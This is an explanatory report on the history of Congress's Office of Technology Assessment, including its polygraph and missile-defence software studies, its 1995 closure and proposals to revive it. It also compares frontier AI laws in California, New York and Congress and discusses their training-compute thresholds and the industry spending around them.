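OTA took most of a decade to win both parties' trust. Erica Goldman, a policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, describes how this happened in the group's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). At first, board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977, OTA's first director, Daddario, had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. John Gibbons, a physicist who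 became director in 1979, kept the office out of party fights.

### Lie detectors

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive meant to stop leaks of secret information. It let agencies require employees to take a polygraph test, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In October the Justice Department announced that agencies could also use the tests to screen staff who handled highly secret material.

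Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, a New York Republican on the committee, were both lawyers. They asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether polygraph tests worked. OTA answered in November 1983 with *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*. At the committee's request, the report covered only the scientific evidence and left out privacy, ethics and constitutional questions.

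OTA found some evidence that polygraphs did better than chance in criminal investigations, where the examiner asks about a known event. In the field studies it reviewed, examiners caught about 86% of guilty people on average but also judged about 19% of innocent people deceptive. Results varied widely among studies. OTA found hardly any research on using polygraphs to screen employees.

Even if those averages held outside criminal cases, screening would be nearly useless. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people, ten of whom have leaked secrets. The tests would catch about nine of the leakers and accuse about 190 innocent people, so roughly 95% of the accused would be innocent. Cryptographers later raised the same problem about scanning everyone's messages for rare crimes.

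The House Committee on Government Operations devoted a section of its report on the directive to the study, and Brooks introduced a bill to restrict polygraph tests. The White House suspended the plan early in 1984. In 1988 Congress passed, and Reagan signed, a law barring most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants.

OTA deserves only part of the credit. The directive also required officials to submit their writings for government review for the rest of their lives, and much of the opposition was to that requirement. When the White House revived wider polygraph testing in 1985, George Shultz, the secretary of state and an economist, stopped it by publicly hinting that he would resign. The 1988 law exempted the government, which still tests intelligence staff. But OTA did answer a narrow factual question within months, for a committee chair who had the power to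 use the answer.

### Software for a missile shield

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for weapons in space and on the ground that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Critics nicknamed it Star Wars. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter thought a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused.

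The software was a separate problem, because within about half an hour computers would have to find thousands of warheads among decoys, assign a weapon to each and adjust as the enemy destroyed parts of the system. Early estimates put the program at about ten million lines of code, and nobody could test it against a real attack. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in 1985, arguing that no one would ever have good reason to trust such software. The rest of the panel thought the software was feasible if the parts of the system could work fairly independently.

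Experts therefore had no consensus when OTA took up the question. Its report, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, became public in 1988 after a long security review. OTA concluded that the system had a significant chance of "catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a war.

Congress did not cancel the programme, but it continued to give Reagan less money than he asked for each year. In August 1988 he vetoed a defence bill partly because of those cuts. President George H. W. Bush scaled the plan down in 1991 to defend against small attacks, and President Bill Clinton closed the organisation that ran it in 1993. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, which explains the change better than any report does.

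Supporters could accept OTA's finding and still want the shield, because even an unreliable defence might make a surprise attack harder to plan. Some also valued the programme as a bargaining chip in arms talks. Software engineers had no special authority on these judgments about strategy and risk.

OTA's work also drew opposition. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, as saying the office "got into trouble in part" because of its very visible studies of the Star Wars missile defense program.

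### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, after promising smaller government. Newt Gingrich, the new House speaker, had a doctorate in history and liked to talk about technology, but he disliked OTA. In 1995 Congress cut its committee staff, shrank its audit office (GAO), and eliminated OTA's funding.

Critics had three main complaints:

- It was slow. A full assessment often took 18 months or more, so some arrived after the vote they were meant to inform.
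- It duplicated other work, since Congress could also ask GAO, the Congressional Research Service or the National Academies of Sciences.
- It was biased. Democrats had controlled the House throughout its life, and some conservatives thought its work on missile defence and other subjects leaned their way.

The complaint about speed was fair. The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was weaker at the time. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, told the Senate that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% of GAO's, and that GAO relied on OTA for technical material. The charge of bias has some support in the office's early years but much less afterwards. Grassley and other Republicans who worked with the office praised its analyses. That June a majority of the House voted to keep a smaller version of the office, but the Senate did not keep the funding.

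Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, argued that OTA stayed neutral to survive. An adviser to a president has one boss and does well by supporting that boss's plans. OTA answered to two parties, two chambers and many committees, any of which could hurt it, so it did best by taking no side. Bimber also noted that OTA's role was less formal than those of its sister agencies.

Will Rinehart, a technology policy analyst, used this account in Cato Unbound to explain the closure. OTA had few enemies because it avoided fights, but it had also built no constituency to defend it. Rinehart suggested a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. That seems doubtful, because an office that depended on the Democrats would have been an even more obvious target in 1995.

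The Congressional Budget Office also produced figures that annoyed Republicans, but Congress's budget procedures depend on its cost estimates, whereas no procedure depended on reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

Betsy Wright Hawkings, a congressional chief of staff for most of 25 years, said in the same debate that most ordinary members did not know OTA existed. She also blamed OTA for the House's primitive computer network, which was never its job. Her first point fits OTA's rules, though, since members who did not lead a committee had no right to request a study.

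In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran 2026), Max Moran, an advocate who writes about corporate influence, blames OTA's closure on a conservative attack on independent expertise. Erica Goldman attributes it to low demand, because too few members used the office. Gingrich's hostility helps explain why OTA was on the list of cuts, and low demand explains why so few members fought to save it. Of the two causes, low demand is the one that designers of a new office can address.

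### The Facebook hearing of 2018

Senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, on 10 April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of the site's users. Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Utah Republican and a lawyer, asked how Zuckerberg sustained a business model in which users didn't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. People often cite the clip as evidence that Congress did not understand the internet.

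Hatch almost certainly knew the answer. Moments earlier he had said that sites that charge nothing get value from users in some other way. "Nothing in life is free," he said, arguing that companies should be open about the exchange. He also chaired a Senate Republican task force on technology. His question was the kind lawyers ask to get a witness to state a known fact for the record. It was badly timed, and he did nothing with the reply, but it is poor evidence that he didn't understand the business model.

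Other senators did make technical mistakes. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether advertisers learned anything from "emailing within WhatsApp", which carries encrypted messages, not email. His worry that private messages might shape adverts was reasonable, and a technical aide could have quickly corrected the wording.

Legislators' technical fluency was not a good guide to the quality of their questions. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican and lawyer known for avoiding email, asked Zuckerberg to name Facebook's biggest competitor. Zuckerberg could not name a direct competitor, and whether Facebook had any became a central issue in the later antitrust case against the company.

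The next day, in the House, Jerry McNerney of California, a mathematician, asked whether users could download everything Facebook held about them, including the websites they had visited. Zuckerberg said yes. McNerney replied that his staff had downloaded their own data that morning and found no browsing history. Zuckerberg later corrected his testimony. McNerney's training may have helped him see what to ask, but the question was strong because his staff had run a test that any aide could have run. Richard Blumenthal's staff later ran a test of their own with a fake Instagram account.

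The hearing's format was a bigger problem than the senators' ages. More than 40 senators had five minutes each, so a witness could give a vague answer and wait for the time to run out. Berin Szóka, a technology lawyer who took part in the 2019 debate, thought that better staffing "wouldn't transform this charade", though it would shift some power from agencies to legislators.

### What replaced OTA

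Congress had begun to rebuild some technical capacity before the hearing. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 (Sargent, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). In 2019 it set up a science, technology assessment and analytics team with 49 staff and planned to expand it to 140. Transformer put the team's size at more than 100 in 2026.

GAO told Duffany that the team had published close to 40 assessments by September 2025, along with two-page "Spotlights" on subjects such as AI agents. That is more than twice as many assessments in six years as GAO had produced in the previous 17, though far fewer than OTA produced. The team also advises members and their staff directly. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not an equal replacement for OTA. GAO's main job is still auditing. Grassley's old comparison of doctorates no longer applies to its technical staff, but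 the team has no board of legislators from both parties to vouch for it.

GAO's science and technology team is also easier to cut than a separate office. In 2025 a House spending bill proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, and Gene Dodaro, its head, warned that this would force him to curtail science and technology work. Republicans were unhappy with GAO's rulings on President Donald Trump's spending decisions, but those rulings had nothing to do with its scientists. Congress eventually left the budget roughly level.

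Fellowships bring in people who know the technology from practice. Scientific societies have paid for scientists to spend a year on congressional staffs since 1973. Rush Holt, a physicist and former fellow, later won a House seat in New Jersey and repeatedly tried to restore OTA's funding. TechCongress runs a similar program for technologists. In 2016 it placed Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher with a doctorate in informatics, on the staff of Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and a lawyer. Soghoian stayed after his fellowship ended.

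In 2023 Wyden revealed that governments were demanding records of smartphone notifications from Apple and Google, a kind of surveillance the companies had not disclosed. Apple soon began requiring a judge's order for such requests. The case shows what a legislator with no technical training can find out with a good specialist on staff, though one well-chosen example does not prove that fellowships work in general.

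Donors outside Congress pay for these posts. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for the Horizon Fellowship, which places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation had also given $30 million to OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' work. Politico also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AI fellows in Senate offices.

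The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for staff already in government, and Stanford University holds a yearly AI boot camp for congressional aides. Nobody has measured how much any of these programmes changes legislation. The objection to the funding applies even if fellows don't take orders, because a donor can influence policy by choosing which kind of expert to send. Kosar likes the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on private money "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

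Companies fill much of the remaining gap with briefings. Six large technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Moran. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, told Transformer that aides come to him saying their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. He pointed out that Nvidia employs many of the people who know most about chips but also earns its revenue from selling chips. An aide who has learned about chips only from Nvidia has no independent way to judge what Nvidia says about export rules. This is Levy's problem of where a novice's first trusted source comes from.

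### Germany and Britain

Both Germany's parliament and Britain's set up technology offices shortly before OTA closed, and both still have them.

| | OTA (1972–95) | Germany's TAB (since 1990) | Britain's POST (since 1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works there | Its own staff, plus contractors | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract to the Bundestag | A small staff, plus doctoral students on placements |
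| Who oversees it | 12 legislators, half from each party | The Bundestag's research committee | MPs, members of the House of Lords and outside scientists |
| Main product | Long assessments | Long assessments and shorter papers | Briefings of about four pages |

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) was first funded by donations because Margaret Thatcher's government would not pay for it. Parliament later took over the cost and made the office permanent in 2001. Its briefings are short enough for an MP to read before a debate. Research councils pay for many of the doctoral students who write them, so POST costs Parliament little.

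Germany's office, whose name translates as the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, resembles OTA more closely. Each party group names a member to handle the office's work, and these members try to agree on which studies to order. The office published a study of ChatGPT within about six months of the program's release, which is quick for a long report. Congress had no comparable body, although GAO published a short explainer on generative AI at about the same time.

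Neither office has faced OTA's hardest test, a new majority that wanted to cut the legislature's own budget as an example to the rest of the government. They also mainly help members question ministers, because German and British ministries draft most bills. Congress writes more of its own law, so it needs more advice. The two small offices have survived in parliaments that need them less, which suggests that low cost and a modest role protect such a body better than importance does.

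### The 2026 bill

Five House members introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. Bill Foster, Jay Obernolte and Sean Casten have technical training, and Casten's degrees are in biochemistry and biochemical engineering. Obernolte is the only Republican among the five. Don Beyer owned car dealerships and enrolled in a machine learning degree while in Congress. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, was a school literature teacher.

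Casten gave a good reason for the bill in the sponsors' press release, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He said he was confident he could judge energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Members with technical training may see the need for staff more clearly because they know the limits of their own knowledge.

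The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could take on scientists and engineers for up to a year while they are on leave from universities, companies or research groups. It would also coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. It would still carry out long assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

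The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about speed. Takano's previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), addressed the other weakness, which was that most members could not use OTA. It would have let any member request a study and let staff give briefings without the board's approval. To prevent favouritism, the office would have had to accept about equal numbers of requests from the two parties.

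One-year staff appointments are a weaker idea. These staff would know the latest technology, but they would leave just as they had learned how Congress works, and nobody would remember why earlier proposals like the Clipper chip had failed. An engineer on leave from a company also expects to go back to it, which could create a conflict of interest. A permanent core of staff would reduce both problems.

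The bill provides no money. Sponsors have most recently asked for $6 million a year, about 13% of OTA's last budget adjusted for inflation. Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving OTA, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

Support has also been limited and mostly Democratic. Duffany counts 51 co-sponsors for the 2019 version, including one Republican, then 31 and 11 for the next two, all Democrats. Takano's office needs Republicans like Obernolte because the other party can easily close an agency that one party creates alone. In 2018 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that favoured a revival, listed the objections it expected: cost, embarrassment at reversing the 1995 decision, suspicion of bias, and fear of more bureaucracy and regulation.

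Congress has cheaper alternatives. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress asked to study the problem, recommended in 2019 that Congress build up GAO and the Congressional Research Service and appoint a science and technology adviser. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA because GAO was already building a replacement.

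In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, published draft bills along both lines. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser's office as a central point of contact. Strengthening the GAO team is probably better value at these prices, since it already has more than 100 people, while $6 million would pay for a few dozen in the adviser's office.

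### Getting members to ask

Erica Goldman thinks the hard part is demand for advice. She uses a test from research on scientific advice, which holds that advice affects decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and relevant to what people are deciding. Gibbons's careful neutrality gave OTA credibility and legitimacy but made it less relevant to the disputes members cared about. The same research found that efforts to improve one quality usually weaken the others. A two-week answer during a dispute will be more relevant than a two-year study, but also easier to get wrong and easier to call partisan.

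Congressional staff do want some kinds of advice. In interviews for the 2019 study, they asked for more personal consultation and for a "standing roster of experts" they could call, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. A telephone line would meet those requests better than a library of long reports, and Hammond's callers want the same sort of help.

Congress may not want more technical advice. Rinehart pointed out that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) when members of both parties wanted to check the president's power, and he saw little of that desire in 2019. Kosar says that Congress could fund its support agencies at any level it liked but does not seem to want to spend more. Members who have chosen a position out of party loyalty or as part of a deal have little use for a neutral assessment and may prefer not to have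 one on the record.

Brooks's request in 1983 suggests when members do ask for technical advice. He disagreed with the president, he chaired the committee with jurisdiction, and the dispute depended partly on a fact he did not know. The Democrats who will run both chambers from January 2027 will also face a president they oppose, so more chairs may be in his position.

The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, but Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA. Leaders of the new Congress could still appoint a board and put money for the office in a spending bill. A House committee included $6 million in 2019, but the Senate took it out.

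## AI laws and the legislators who wrote them

Congress has not brought back its technical office, but legislators have started writing AI laws without it. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 state legislatures in 2026. Many of them deal with one use of AI, such as hiring or policing. Four of the best-known texts instead put duties on the companies that build the most powerful systems, called frontier models. The legislators who wrote them range from a lawyer to a congressman with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, so comparing the texts gives a rough idea of what technical training changes.

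| Text | Lead authors and their training | Main duties on developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener (law) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Scott Wiener (law) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Alex Bores (computer science), Andrew Gounardes (law) | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
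| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (engineering and AI), Lori Trahan (international affairs) | Address and disclose catastrophic risks, twice-yearly audits | Discussion draft |

### California's first attempt

Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, has a law degree from Harvard and worked as a lawyer for the city before he entered politics. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

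- write a safety plan before training a model, and follow it;
- be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack that killed many people or did $500 million of damage;
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill's author was a lawyer, but it had technical backers. In California, a bill's official sponsors are outside groups that support it and often help draft it. One of this bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher. Legislators also rewrote the bill repeatedly in response to criticism. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts ten major revisions before it passed.

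Leading AI researchers split over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. LeCun opposed it, along with Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep learning team, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image collection helped start the field's boom.

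They disagreed partly about a forecast. Hinton and Bengio thought that models might soon help someone kill large numbers of people, while LeCun thought such fears far-fetched. Nobody in 2024 had data that could settle this.

Supporters and critics also disagreed about who should be responsible for misuse. Ng compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted governments to regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. Supporters replied that only the developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before thousands of other companies build on it.

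Li worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, so she feared companies would stop publishing models and universities would lose access to them. Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls. That answered part of her objection, but companies still had reason to worry about what strangers might do with a published model.

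Goldman's advice to look at experts' interests does not settle the dispute. LeCun worked for Meta, which publishes open models and opposed the bill, and Ng and Li both had stakes in AI start-ups. Among the bill's supporters, Hinton had left Google and Bengio was an academic. But Anthropic, which competes with Meta, tentatively supported an amended version, as did Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. An untrained governor who wanted to follow the experts would still have had to decide which ones to follow.

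Gavin Newsom, who studied political science and made his money in wine, vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he also worried about stifling innovation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom then asked Li to help lead an expert group on frontier models. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a mathematician who runs Berkeley's computing college, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. In June 2025 the group recommended more public information about how companies test their models, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and outside checks on companies' claims.

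Wiener built SB 53 around those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and companies with annual revenue over $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), SB 53 was the first state law of its kind.

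Wiener left out the outside audits. Legislators could take the recommendations they liked and drop the rest, as they could with Willis Ware's privacy principles in 1974.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but this cannot fully explain why he signed its successor, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and adds a revenue test that narrows it further. The bills differ far more in the duties they impose than in their coverage. SB 1047 would have had the state judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish how they are addressing the danger.

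That change also avoided the disagreement among researchers. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree that the public should know how companies prepare for one. Li helped lead the group even though she had opposed the first bill. The drawback is that nobody in the state government can stop a release under SB 53, however alarming a company's published results are.

### New York's RAISE Act

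Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech. He left the data company Palantir during Donald Trump's first term over its work on immigration enforcement, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). He and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator and lawyer, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026).

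The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. A distilled model can have much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the training cost, so a simple size limit would miss it. This clause is the best evidence in the four texts that having a technically trained author helps, although a good adviser could have suggested it too.

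Governor Kathy Hochul, a lawyer, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. They replaced the computing test for large developers with California's test of $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

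A first fine is now at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The $30 million fine for repeated violations would have been 6%.

New York's law kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to write detailed rules for AI developers. The office may matter more than the lost fines, because it can fill gaps in the statute without going back to the legislature.

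A computer scientist's bill and a lawyer's bill therefore became nearly the same law. The governors, neither of whom has technical training, had most of the power over policy in both states because they could refuse to sign. Companies also wanted one set of rules. Bores's knowledge of AI had the most influence on the first version of his bill, and much of that version was dropped in negotiation.

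### Whether federal law should override state law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has more relevant training than almost anyone in Congress. He studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology, earned a master's degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded a video game studio. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has no technical training on a strict definition. She studied international affairs at Georgetown, ran a congressman's office and was an executive at a software company.

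In 2025 Obernolte backed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed it as part of Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports.

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. They asked companies, researchers and the public to comment on the 269-page text before they introduced a formal bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models"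 for three years. Auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The three-year freeze would probably suspend both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate developers. Bores has campaigned against federal attempts to block state laws. He and Obernolte have similar degrees but take opposite sides, so their degrees don't predict their positions. Each also found an ally without technical training, Gounardes for Bores and Trahan for Obernolte.

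Supporters of a single federal rule point out that a company trains one model and sells it everywhere. A state that regulates model development in effect regulates it for the whole country, though only that state's voters elected the people who wrote the rule. Opponents answer that Congress has passed no rule to replace the state rules.

The two state laws are similar, which weakens the case for the freeze. A company that complies with California's law has already done most of what New York's will require, so the two laws add little to the patchwork that companies complain about. That patchwork is mostly in the hundreds of bills about how businesses use AI, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft does not directly cover most of those businesses. But more states could pass frontier laws, and they might not all copy California's.

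Although Trahan is a House Democrat, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). In July, House members from both parties introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, which calls for audits and transparency reports from developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

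A week later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive AI framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). In October, House and Senate Democrats published rival plans, one to make it easier for injured people to sue developers and the other to address catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any bill that does not pass by early January will lapse. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' victory but thinks the victory could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

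### The training-compute threshold

SB 1047, SB 53 and the first version of the RAISE Act all used the same number, 10²⁶, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. These numbers count training compute, the arithmetic that a developer's computers do while they train a model. One multiplication or addition is one operation. For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

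Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The EU's threshold is about 30 times that number and the American one about 300 times.

Training a model to the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also cost about $140 million. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 25,000 of them would need almost four months, at a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. Few companies can spend that much on one model, and legislators wanted to exempt start-ups and universities.

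A compute threshold is also practical because developers can work out before training begins how much compute a model will use, whereas tests for dangerous abilities come later and experts argue over the results. Using compute as a measure had some scientific support, because more compute had reliably produced more capable models.

Nobody derived the exact figures from evidence of danger. President Joe Biden used 10²⁶ in an October 2023 order that made companies report large training runs, and the state legislators adopted that figure. The European figure was reportedly a normal negotiating compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, which the European Parliament and the European Commission had wanted, according to Chun and colleagues.

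The thresholds have aged in several ways:

- **Training became more efficient.** The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well under even the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and V3 outperformed the original GPT-4, which had used several times as many.
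- **Developers moved some of the work.** Reasoning models improve their answers by working through a problem at length, and the compute they use while answering does not count as training. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5.
- **Chips multiplied.** Probably no released model had passed 10²⁶ when Wiener introduced SB 1047. Several did in 2025, and by the middle of that year more than 30 had passed 10²⁵.

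The thresholds now miss some capable models and will catch a growing number of ordinary ones. Newsom warned of the first problem in his veto message, and DeepSeek proved him largely right within months, but he then signed a law with the same threshold. Bores had the training to foresee the problem and used that threshold too, so his computer science degree does not seem to have given him a better alternative.

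Revenue, the other test in California and New York, is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of risk. It covers a company with high revenue whether or not its models are dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars without selling a product, so it could build a very powerful model and still count as small.

Dickinson (2026), a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly avoid technology-specific rules. He writes that lawmakers cannot know how a technology will develop, and that agencies find it too slow and legally risky to update their own rules. He would rely instead on the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which judges can apply to any technology. The history of privacy law partly supports him, since Ware's general principles have aged well.

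His argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Courts act after someone has suffered harm, and damages would not make up for thousands of deaths. Legislators can also plan for rules to become outdated. The European Commission may change its threshold without a new law and may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year. The officials who make these updates will need technical knowledge, even when the bill's author is no longer involved.

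### Lobbying and the campaign against Bores

Technology companies spend heavily to influence these laws. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million. These totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI.

The AI industry then began spending on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, supports candidates who favour stricter rules.

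The two sides spent against each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, in which Bores was a candidate. According to Rogelberg, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups on the other side spent $19 million for him. City & State (2026), citing Politico, put the second figure at around $18 million. By either count, AI groups spent more than four times as much on the primary as Anthropic and OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in a year. Gothamist reported that all outside spending on the race passed $39 million, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg to support his former aide Micah Lasher.

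Lasher won, with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35% with most of the ballots counted, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores may have lost because of the attack adverts, but his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, and Lasher was already the favourite. Lasher, also a member of the assembly, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules in Congress. He also told both AI companies that he would not take direction from them.

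Voters rejected the candidate with the computer science degree but still got a similar AI policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple win for AI money.

The spending may matter more as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that each side wanted to show legislators what happens when they lead on AI regulation. Bores said the same about the attacks on him. Rogelberg also cites a poll of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. A legislator has little to gain by defying a $100 million fund over an issue few voters care about.

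### What state AI committees contribute

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up special committees to learn about AI, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. Citing an earlier study, it also states that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. If that were true, it would be useful evidence that learning about a technology leads legislators to act.

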